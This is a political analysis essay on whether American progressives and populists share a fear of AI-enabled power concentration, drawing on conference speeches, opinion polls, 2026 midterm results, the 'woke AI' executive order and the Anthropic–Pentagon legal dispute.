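The conference's sharpest exchange came after a panel on heroism. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis contractor Palantir, had compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, told him that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism. By Nguyen's account, Miller called people in the industry globalist, secular and liberal, and said they wanted mass unemployment followed by "UBI-based communism", in which the state gives everyone a universal basic income. He said they saw humanity as a mere "bootloader" for superintelligence, like the small program that starts a computer. Earlier that day he had called for AI developers to be treated as traitors to the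 nation and apostates from the faith.

Sankar calmly agreed that secular people in Silicon Valley had filled a "God-shaped hole" with faith in artificial general intelligence, but said this did not commit anyone to a transhumanist future. He saw AI as an American tool for enterprising people who wanted to get to work. Hardly anyone seemed persuaded. The populist broadcaster Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, closed the conference by saying of Silicon Valley's engineers, "I don't want them making decisions for the American people", and the crowd applauded.

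Miller is not a typical national conservative, since he had been warning about extinction from AI for years and went to the conference partly to win allies. The applause for Bannon is better evidence of what the audience thought, but a conference audience does not represent the whole Republican Party. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* notes that on the day of Hawley's speech, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was sitting next to President Trump down the street.

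Some of the more conventional Republicans have since joined the sceptics. Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, counts Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah among them, along with Hawley. He lists "the concentration of vast power in the hands of a tiny and unaccountable elite" among the sceptics' main worries, but finds their proposals sometimes vague, especially about jobs. Republicans are uncomfortable with the idea of the government telling businesses whom to employ.

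### What the two sides share

Sanders and Hawley make nearly the same arguments about AI and work. Both mention truck and taxi drivers, quote executives' own predictions of mass job losses, and think AI's owners want power as well as money. In a Senate speech reported by Common Dreams, Sanders asked whether the AI elite believed they had "the divine right to rule". Hawley similarly said that Americans have only one God and therefore "allow no man or class of men to rule over us". This overlap makes it less surprising that Sanders and Bannon spoke at the same assembly in September 2026.

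Progressives and populists disagree about what should happen to people whose jobs disappear. Sanders wants a shorter working week with no loss of pay, and guaranteed housing, health care and education. Hawley sees work as a calling from God and believes a man without it is not free. If Congress taxed AI companies heavily and paid everyone a generous income, Sanders would have much of what he wants, but Miller would see the communism he warned about at NatCon. Miller's side has an argument about power as well as dignity, since people who live on such payments depend on whoever controls them.

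The right also describes AI as a threat to the nation. At a debate in Dallas in September 2026, Joe Allen, a populist critic of AI, called data centres an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" (Smith 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). The phrase applies to AI a fear that conservatives already have, of outsiders who take jobs and don't share local values. It would repel most progressives. The AI Now Institute regards immigration enforcement as the clearest example of AI used to violate people's rights, while national conservatives generally want more enforcement, so they oppose each other on government surveillance of immigrants.

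Progressives and populists agree more easily about protecting families. Hawley called protecting children from chatbots the "lodestar" of regulation, and Sanders also wants safeguards for children. Some speakers at NatCon were even sympathetic to organised labour. Michael Toscano, who directs a conservative family-policy initiative, urged the right to learn from unions' long experience with new machines.

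Hawley came to support government inspection of advanced AI purely because he feared a ruling class. Many people who work on catastrophic risk also want such inspection, but his speech did not mention human extinction. One speech is not enough evidence that the same fear would lead other conservatives to support inspection, and Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who proposed regulating large developers as companies, doubted that it would lead to good policy. Ball told Nguyen that it is possible to have a reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children, but not with people whose real aim is "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists".

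### Populism and the anti-establishment dimension

The political scientist Cas Mudde gave the most widely used definition of populism in *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004). By this definition, populists divide society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and hold that politics should express the people's general will. Mudde calls populism a thin ideology because it implies very little about taxes, borders or religion, so populists have to take their views on those subjects from other ideologies, such as socialism or nationalism. This explains fairly well how Sanders and Hawley can describe the same enemy but want different societies.

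The division is moral, so not every critic of concentrated wealth is a populist. AI Now's argument about cloud contracts doesn't depend on executives' moral character, while Hawley's argument depends on the elite having contempt for the common man.

Surveys suggest that this way of thinking doesn't belong to one party. *American Politics in Two Dimensions* (Uscinski, Enders, Seelig and colleagues, 2021) used two national surveys from 2019 and 2020 to measure party loyalty, ideology, populism, a general readiness to believe in conspiracies, and a tendency to see politics as a battle between good and evil. The answers formed two scales, one for left-right position and one for anti-establishment feeling, rather than the single scale we would expect if anti-establishment feeling were just an extreme form of being left-wing or right-wing. A person's left-right position did little to predict how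 anti-establishment they were, and anti-establishment feeling was associated with support for populist candidates as different as Trump and Sanders.

Neither survey included questions about AI elites, so any prediction about attitudes toward them is an inference. The obvious inference is that a warning about a few billionaires taking control should appeal more to anti-establishment people in both parties than to loyal Democrats and Republicans who still trust institutions. The warning also wouldn't necessarily work best on moderates, because someone between left and right may be happy with the establishment.

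Using such a message carries risks. In the same data, Uscinski and colleagues found that anti-establishment feeling also correlated with conspiracy beliefs, antisocial personality traits and acceptance of political violence. Most people who distrust elites are not violent, but a campaign that calls developers traitors will reach some of the people most likely to take it literally. The audience may also distrust the scientists who warn about AI and the officials who would have to test it, since both can easily be seen as part of the elite.

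### Do populists want power restrained?

Critics of populism argue that populists don't mind concentrated power as long as their own side has it. Populist leaders often attack the courts, independent agencies and legislatures that stop a small group from taking over. To supporters who believe the leader speaks for the people, a judge who blocks the leader looks like part of the corrupt elite.

NatCon's history supports the objection. The Hill's *What to watch in the National Conservatism Conference that’s shaken the right* credits the conference with much of the thinking behind "the aggressive, nationalist power-wielding" of Trump's second term, and many former speakers have joined the administration. Jay Bhattacharya, who attacked technology companies at the 2025 conference, was running the National Institutes of Health at the time. Populists evidently accept agencies as such, and the worry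 is that they object only to agencies and courts that can block the president.

The proposals of AI companies' critics are the best reply to this objection. In his speech, Hawley asked Congress to "open the courtroom doors" so that people could sue AI companies, and he wanted federal inspectors to examine their systems. He also opposed a Republican attempt to stop states from passing their own AI laws. All of this requires working courts and competent officials. The objection has even less force on the left, where the AI Now Institute condemned DOGE for hollowing out federal agencies and wants to restore the institutions "that protect the interests of the public against oligarchy".

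The reply works well against the fear that populists would leave companies unchecked, but it does much less to address the fear of state power. Every restraint in Hawley's speech applies to technology companies, not to a president who uses their systems. His lawsuits and inspections might stop an executive from concentrating power, but they would not stop a president who had an army of obedient machines. Progressives do somewhat better, since Sanders and AI Now also warn about AI surveillance, but their main target is still billionaires.

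## Do voters in both parties share the fear?

Most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to do more about AI. It is harder to tell whether they fear concentrated power in particular, and few seem to have based their votes on that fear in the November 2026 midterms.

Polls often fail to separate dislike of AI companies, fear of their power, and willingness to vote on that fear. One voter may think AI companies are greedy and fill the internet with rubbish, but never have considered whether those companies could end up running the country. Another may worry about that and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Neither gives politicians much reason to act, because neither would leave their party over AI.

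### Big Tech or big government?

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a poll of 1,002 registered voters, which a Democratic firm and a Republican firm ran from 12 to 15 June 2026. The firms asked whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. Big Tech got 52 percent and big government 47 percent. In 2019, 35 percent had chosen Big Tech and 58 percent big government.

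The 5-point lead could easily be a tie. The margin of error is 3 points for each share but about 6 for the gap between them, because a voter who switches sides changes both numbers. But Big Tech went from 23 points behind in 2019 to 5 ahead in 2026, a shift far too large to be chance. A change of president can't explain it either, because Trump was in office both times. Some of the shift may have come from people who used to be undecided, since 7 percent gave neither answer in 2019, compared with 1 percent in 2026.

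Republicans and independents were split on the question, and very conservative voters chose government over Big Tech by 11 points. Big Tech's overall lead must therefore come mostly from Democrats, who chose it even though a president they opposed ran the government. The even split among Republicans is still notable, given their party's long tradition of fearing the state.

The question forces people to rank two fears, so it doesn't measure how strong either one is. It also doesn't offer an option for voters who worry most about a government and a company acting together, as in 80,000 Hours' scenario of a joint council, and it isn't specifically about AI. In the same poll, 79 percent said that they control technology and 20 percent said that it controls them, almost the same as nearly 30 years ago. Many voters evidently regard Big Tech as a threat to the country without feeling that it has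 much control over them personally.

### Sixteen worries about AI

The research site Clearer Thinking asked about power more directly. In October 2025, it recruited 403 people in the United States online and had them rate 16 possible concerns about AI, shown in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Travis M. describes the survey in *What concerns people about AI?*

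Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, the use of AI for authoritarian control, job losses and concentration of power. Inequality ranked eleventh. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every mental task, ranked thirteenth, although many people who work on catastrophic risk would put it at or near the top.

This ranking seems to favour advocates who would rather talk about power than about runaway machines, though the study's wording may have contributed to it. The study defined superintelligence as a "hypothetical scenario" but described authoritarian control as AI "being used" by regimes and other powerful entities. People may have rated superintelligence lower because its definition made it sound speculative. Authoritarian control scored clearly higher than superintelligence, but many neighbouring concerns in the middle of the ranking scored too close together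 for a sample of this size to separate, so a difference such as that between fifth and seventh place means little.

People who worried about one danger also tended to worry about the others. A single factor, roughly a person's general unease about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in all the answers. Some of the concern about power is probably this general unease.

Travis M. also checked whether conservatives and progressives worried about different things, using the correlation coefficient, r. It ranges from −1, where one answer falls in a straight line as the other rises, to 1, where both rise together in a straight line, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. More conservative people were less concerned about inequality (r = −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (r = −0.16). Both links are weak. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one answer that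 goes with the other, which is about 5 percent for inequality and under 3 percent for discrimination.

None of the other concerns, including authoritarian control and concentration of power, had a notable link with conservatism. This was true even of ideological bias in AI, which in Washington is largely a conservative complaint. If left and right disagree about inequality but not about power, advocates could lose conservatives by talking about the gap between rich and poor instead of control.

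A sample of 403 could easily have missed a modest difference. Travis M. counted a correlation as notable only if it was stronger than 0.15. If the true population correlation between conservatism and concern about power were −0.10, meaning conservatives were slightly less worried, a study of this size would get a result beyond −0.15 only about 15 percent of the time and would otherwise list no link. The correlation could also be close to zero if people at both political extremes worried a lot and moderates worried little, which is quite plausible for a fear with so much anti-establishment appeal. The participants also weren't typical Americans, since they had signed up to take online studies and three-quarters said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI.

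A bigger problem is that the definition of the concern covered control by "a small number of individuals, corporations, or governments". A progressive could think of Elon Musk, a libertarian could think of a federal agency, and both could say they were extremely concerned. When Fox made voters choose between those two threats, Republicans divided. The two results are fairly consistent if people in both parties dislike the idea of a few people controlling AI but disagree about which few to worry about.

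### What the wording and the sponsor add

Advocacy groups often report much larger majorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave people pairs of opposing statements and asked which they preferred. On concentration, 69 percent wanted to prevent AI monopolies and ensure that the benefits are shared broadly, not captured by a small group. Another 16 percent preferred the view that concentration is natural and that policy shouldn't punish size with antitrust or forced sharing.

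The margin of error is 4.7 points, so chance can't explain a 53-point lead, but the wording might explain a good part of it. Each statement combines two ideas. A voter who doesn't mind monopolies but would like a share of the money will probably pick the first statement, while a voter who dislikes both monopolies and redistribution has no good option. The words "punish" and "forced" also make the second statement sound unpleasant. A harder question is whether the government should limit one company's share of the AI market even if that made AI more expensive or slowed it down. Very likely, less than 69 percent would say yes.

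The institute gives the party split only for its overall vision of AI, which 89 percent of Harris voters and 73 percent of Trump voters preferred to fast, lightly regulated development. That vision included preventing concentrated power, but also human control, privacy, corporate accountability and protection for children, so a Trump voter could have chosen it only to protect their children from chatbots. In another question, 72 percent agreed that AI companies must not have "undue influence" over the rules that govern them, but "undue" already means "too much", so the statement is hard to disagree with.

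The institute published these results alongside a declaration containing the principles it had tested, and invited people to endorse the declaration. A sponsor with a cause chooses the questions and has a strong incentive to pick ones that make the cause look popular, though that doesn't make the answers false.

Industry groups do the same in the other direction. The *National Tech Attitudes Survey* (2025), from the technology trade association TechNet, polled 2,020 registered voters in April 2025. Half supported antitrust efforts to break up large businesses, but only 25 percent of all voters polled and 9 percent of Republicans supported breaking up American tech companies. Breaking up a company is a harsher step than preventing a monopoly, and the word "American" may have made people think of foreign competitors. Neither 69 percent nor 25 percent is the true level of support for acting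 against concentration, because the public probably has no settled view of the details.

The Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology companies, also has an obvious interest in the subject. Its founding members and largest funders include Yelp and Proton, an email and privacy company. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports the association's YouGov survey of 1,275 adults from 6 to 13 July 2026. Seventy-one percent said that the big tech companies have too much power, and 2 percent said too little. Sixty-eight percent supported using existing antitrust laws against these companies, and 3 percent were opposed. Nearly three in ten took neither side on antitrust, so opinion may be less firm than the margin suggests. Axios says the findings cut across political lines but gives no figures for each party.

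The survey helps separate fear of the companies' power from dislike of their products. Almost three-quarters of respondents had used AI in the past three months, and more than three in five of those users reported a good experience. So plenty of people enjoy AI but think its makers are too powerful. Nearly half, however, trusted no institution to manage AI, whether large companies, small businesses, Congress or the Trump administration. Those people may share the fear of concentrated power and still oppose any law that puts someone in charge of addressing it.

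AI may have little to do with the 71 percent. The Pew Research Center found in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, that 68 percent of Americans thought major technology companies had too much power and influence in the economy. The questions differ slightly, but the results show no sign of a surge in concern. In a poll of 1,200 voters for two progressive groups that year, reported by Common Dreams (2021), 81 percent agreed when asked whether large tech companies have too much power over politics and government. People tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them, which may partly explain the higher figure. In that poll, 96 percent of Republicans agreed, compared with two-thirds of voters who leaned Democratic. Five years later, Republicans were the ones split in Fox's poll, so which party resents the companies more may depend partly on who holds power.

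### Wanting regulation

Majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. Its nationally representative survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted from 17 February to 20 March 2026, found that 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans held this view. Overall, 65 percent said the government had done too little, 26 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much.

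This is good evidence that a majority in both parties wants regulation, though the majority is thin among Republicans. The sponsor was not selling anything, and people could easily say they were content. But wanting regulation is different from fearing concentrated power. Someone might want rules against deepfakes or job losses, and a libertarian who fears government control over AI would presumably answer "too much".

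People who want more regulation also disagree about who should do it. SAN's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* contrasts Steve Bannon with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Both say Washington is doing too little. Casar wants Congress to write limits into law and pay regulators to enforce them, while Bannon wants the president to use his power directly against the industry. A pollster asking whether they want more regulation would record the same answer from both men, even though Bannon's approach would give one person more power.

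Democrats and Republicans may agree that somebody should regulate AI, but they don't want the same people in charge of it. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought so. This was the smallest party gap of the eight, as the researchers emphasise, but it was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy.

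### Did the fear change any votes?

Voters could act on these opinions in the midterms. Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, were among the most discussed topics of the campaign. Commentators later disagreed about whether the issue had mattered, largely because pollsters had asked about it in different ways.

Few voters name AI when asked for a single issue. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. In an NBC News poll from October, 3 percent named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. About four in ten voters named the economy in an Associated Press survey (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026).

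The numbers are very different when voters can call as many issues important as they like. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which a majority said that data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81 percent consider it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". Because the question combines the two, a voter who cares only about jobs would also say yes.

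The second kind of question exaggerates concern because it is easy to tell a pollster that an issue is important. The first kind can understate it, since an issue that every voter ranked second would score zero. A fairer test lets people choose several issues. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) did this in the spring with senior congressional staff, who had to pick the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Only 6 percent picked AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties, while 93 percent picked inflation. The staff were guessing about voters before the campaign was fully under way. Still, their guesses matter even if they are wrong, because staff advise members of Congress on what is worth their time.

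The best evidence on actual votes comes from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In its exit polls, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but many of them would have done so anyway.

Results from individual races are harder to interpret. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records it rated as favourable to the AI industry. That proves little unless we know how many winning Republicans had similar records, and it was a terrible year for Republicans generally. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests this was because candidates in both parties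 had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set them apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message.

South Carolina's Senate race came closer to a fight over concentrated power. Annie Andrews beat a Republican incumbent whom her ads called "Data Center Darline" and portrayed as the president's puppet. The incumbent had received $4.5 million from the AI industry, according to Newsweek. The ads combined corporate money, presidential power and the cost of living, so nobody can tell which of these messages won votes, or whether any did.

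Voters were far more decisive when the ballot question was only about data centres. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted. Members of Congress are more divided. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, although the parties were close on its other AI topics.

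Voters in both parties agreed on local measures but not in the congressional races, probably because a Republican can vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat. But these votes are only loosely connected to AI-enabled power concentration. According to Reason, people mainly worry that data centres will raise their electricity bills. They also worry about water and the environment. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance, which was the closest these voters came to the fears of libertarians and progressives.

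The fear may have influenced more votes as part of a broader concern about democracy. In the Associated Press survey, about three in ten voters called the state of democracy the most important issue, and Hartig (2026) found in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that clear majorities of both parties' voters considered the future of democracy very important. Anyone who fears rule by a few billionaires or an unaccountable president could reasonably answer this way. But Democrats and Republicans often blame each other for the danger to democracy, and a voter can be very worried about it without thinking about AI.

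## Does the fear change sides when power changes hands?

The fear partly changes sides. After Donald Trump returned to the White House, Democrats became much more suspicious of federal power and Republicans became somewhat less suspicious, although most Republicans still think the government has too much power. Politicians and campaign groups vary more. Some have opposed the same kind of power under both parties, while others stopped objecting once their own side had it.

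The sceptical hypothesis is that people fear power mainly when their opponents hold it. A Republican who worried about Biden's officials censoring chatbots would relax once Trump appointed the officials, and a Democrat would start to worry. Over several years, pollsters would find plenty of fear in both parties, but at different times, and few people would ever want to restrain a president they had voted for.

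If this is right, worry in each party should fall sharply when its own candidate takes office, and politicians should defend conduct they used to condemn. If it's wrong, much of the worry should remain, and some people should criticise their own side even when doing so hurts them. A swing in the polls doesn't prove partisanship by itself, because presidents behave differently. Someone who fears power on principle would also become more worried if a president started sending soldiers into cities. The best evidence would come from interviewing the same people under both presidents, or from asking them to judge the same act by each, but most polls do neither. The Fox News poll in which Big Tech overtook big government can't settle the question either, since Trump was president in both years it compared.

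### Distrust of government

Gallup's *Record-High 62% Say U.S. Government Has Too Much Power* has the longest record, covering 2002 to 2025. The 62 percent is the 2025 figure, up from 51 percent a year earlier. The table gives the percentage of each party's supporters, including independents who lean towards it, who thought the federal government had too much power.

| President | Republicans | Democrats |
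|---|---|---|
| Obama | 74 to 82 | 36 (final year) |
| Trump, first term | about 67 (one reading) | 44 to 50 |
| Biden, 2024 | 75 | 25 |
| Trump, 2025 | 58 | 66 |

Democrats fit the sceptical hypothesis fairly well. Only 25 percent of them gave this answer in 2024, so at most a quarter can have held the view under both Biden and Trump. Gallup also reported during the Bush years that the Democratic figure had risen by 20 points between 2002 and 2005, while the Republican figure had risen by five.

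Republicans fit this pattern less well. In 2024, 75 percent of them were worried, and in 2025, 58 percent were. Together those shares exceed 100 percent by 33 points, so if the party's membership stayed the same, between 33 and 58 percent of Republicans were worried in both years. Semafor's *The issues where Democrats and Republicans have moved farthest apart* finds that people trust the government more when their own party holds the White House, but that Republicans have grown more distrustful over the long run, even with a Republican in office.

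Trump's actions explain some of the Democratic swing. Gallup points to a record number of executive orders, the use of the military inside the country and tariffs imposed without Congress. Democrats reacted far less to his first term, when he used his powers less aggressively, so party can't be the whole explanation. But Republicans watched the same events and became less worried. Perhaps they approved of how Trump used his power, which is roughly what the sceptic predicts.

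Democrats still want an active government, and seem to object mainly to who is running it. Gallup also asks whether the government is doing too many things that should be left to individuals and businesses. In 2025, 34 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans said yes, both close to their long-term averages.

Both parties do share some of these views at the same time. In June, Florida State University (2026) reported that majorities of both parties considered federal influence excessive in most of the five sectors it asked about, which included health care, banking and technology. Yet majorities in both parties told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. These views are compatible if people want rules for AI companies without giving the president more control, but many have probably never had to reconcile them.

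### Who trusts the government to regulate AI?

Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal from 2024. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans in 2024.

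The parties did swap places, but more than half of each was sceptical both times. If neither party's membership changed, the same arithmetic as before implies that at least 28 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans lacked confidence under both presidents. Pew asked its question between 17 and 23 February 2026, so the public break between Trump and Anthropic on 27 February can't have affected the answers.

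A lack of confidence in the government is different from a fear of its power, though. People who lack confidence may expect the government to abuse its control over AI, regulate incompetently, or do nothing. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that Trump would let AI companies "do whatever they want". She would presumably tell Pew that she had no confidence in the government, but she is worried about the companies' power.

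An earlier Pew survey, reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), suggests that Democrats object to the current regulator more than to regulation. Among Democrats, 54 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and only 36 percent trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54 percent trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU. About half of each party felt more concerned than excited about AI, so the parties could be equally uneasy about the technology and still disagree about who should control it.

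### Feelings about the companies

Opinions of AI companies have shifted too, even though elections don't change who owns them. Pew found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly rose from 59 to 65 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 60 to 53 percent. The gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12.

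The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies, shows a similar split. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The partisan gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. These gaps are differences in reputation scores, not in the share of people who view a company unfavorably, and a company's reputation depends on much besides its power.

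Democrats may have come to see the industry as part of Trump's side. That would explain the shift, because if voters see the president and the companies as allies, their fear of corporate oligarchy will change with the party that holds the presidency. In a December 2025 poll of 1,800 registered voters, reported in Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties*, 49 percent thought Trump's AI policies served a pro-Big Tech agenda. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big companies, helped run the poll, and Axios gave no party breakdown.

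Worry about jobs may matter as well. In the Harris survey, 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, and Axios noted that younger voters, who are anxious about entry-level work, lean left. Worry about jobs might have grown under any president.

### The "woke AI" order

Conservatives spent years objecting to officials who tried to influence what platforms published. In July 2025 Trump gave officials some influence over what chatbots say, through an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Agencies may buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and neutrality means that the developer hasn't deliberately built partisan judgements into the model's answers. In the order, Trump singled out diversity,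 equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. A company that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

The order is milder than its title suggests. It applies only to models the government buys, it allows exceptions for national security systems, and developers can show neutrality by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions. Trump also wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public's questions has a legitimate interest in accurate answers, like any other customer.

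On the right, the clearest objections came from libertarians. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute argued that objectivity is hard to define, that technical attempts to remove bias have not worked, and that foreign customers would not want models shaped by the American government. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, thought the order was fairly light-handed. Many other conservatives welcomed it as a response to episodes like Gemini's historical pictures.

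The main danger is that a rule for federal purchases could change the answers everyone else gets. A company that trains one model for all its customers might change that model to keep its government contracts. This isn't inevitable, because developers can also build separate versions, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov for national security users. The risk depends on how much a separate version costs and how vaguely officials define neutrality.

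If President Harris had told agencies to buy only models free of "misinformation", with her appointees deciding what counted, most conservatives would probably have called it jawboning, even though the order covered only federal contracts. Libertarians at Cato would have objected to that order too, since Cato was already defending companies' right to sell biased products in 2024, under Biden.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

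The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, is a harder test because each side accused the other of seizing power. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a relationship that was good at first. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control. With those limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

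That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

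Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. On 27 February Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, such supply chain designations normally apply to American adversaries such as China. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. So competition between AI companies, which libertarians count on to restrain private power, also made it easier for the government to punish Anthropic for refusing.

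Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily sided with Anthropic on 26 March. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only its claim that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but held that it could not try to cripple Anthropic for criticising it.

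A month later the Washington court ruled the other way, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause military operations to fail. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed Katsas, which fits the sceptical hypothesis, but this is weak evidence because there are only two judges and they applied different laws.

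In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

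The political reaction largely followed party lines. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the April ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness". After the September ruling, Eastman (2026) wrote in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, that the court had affirmed Hegseth's central point. Elizabeth Warren, who had campaigned to break up the big technology companies, said the designation looked like retaliation.

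There were exceptions. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was not running again, criticised the Pentagon for fighting a supplier in public. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, condemned the designation as an attempt to destroy a private company. Cato and FIRE joined a brief supporting Anthropic. A trade association for technology companies also voiced concern in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026), though its members have an obvious interest in avoiding the same treatment.

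In this dispute the usual fears changed sides. Trump accused a private company of dictating to an elected government, which is roughly how progressives describe corporate oligarchy. Democrats defended a company partly owned by Amazon and Google against the state. Progressives had opposed mass surveillance for years, so it is too harsh to say, as a sceptic might, that the Democrats chose their principles to suit the dispute. The same charge may be too harsh on some Republicans, because someone can consistently believe that elected officials should command the army without companies limiting them. But a Republican who believes this should also have accepted it when Biden was giving the orders.

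Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the government "a warning shot" for AI-enabled power concentration. It illustrates the problem well because a victory for either side leaves few people in charge. If Anthropic wins, its executives keep some say over how the government uses AI. If the government wins, officials can punish a developer that refuses to help with surveillance.

Republican voters, at least, don't seem to have turned against Anthropic. In the Harris ranking published in May, its reputation score differed by only 1 point between the parties, and it placed 15th overall while OpenAI placed 68th. Axios gave no earlier score for Anthropic, so the ranking can't show whether the dispute changed its standing. Many Republicans may also not have heard about the dispute.

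### Did Republicans follow Trump on AI risk?

Trump's statements on AI risk shifted during the autumn of 2026, which offers a rough test of whether Republican voters take their opinions from him. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. If Republicans were following him, their worry should have fallen in September and perhaps recovered in early November.

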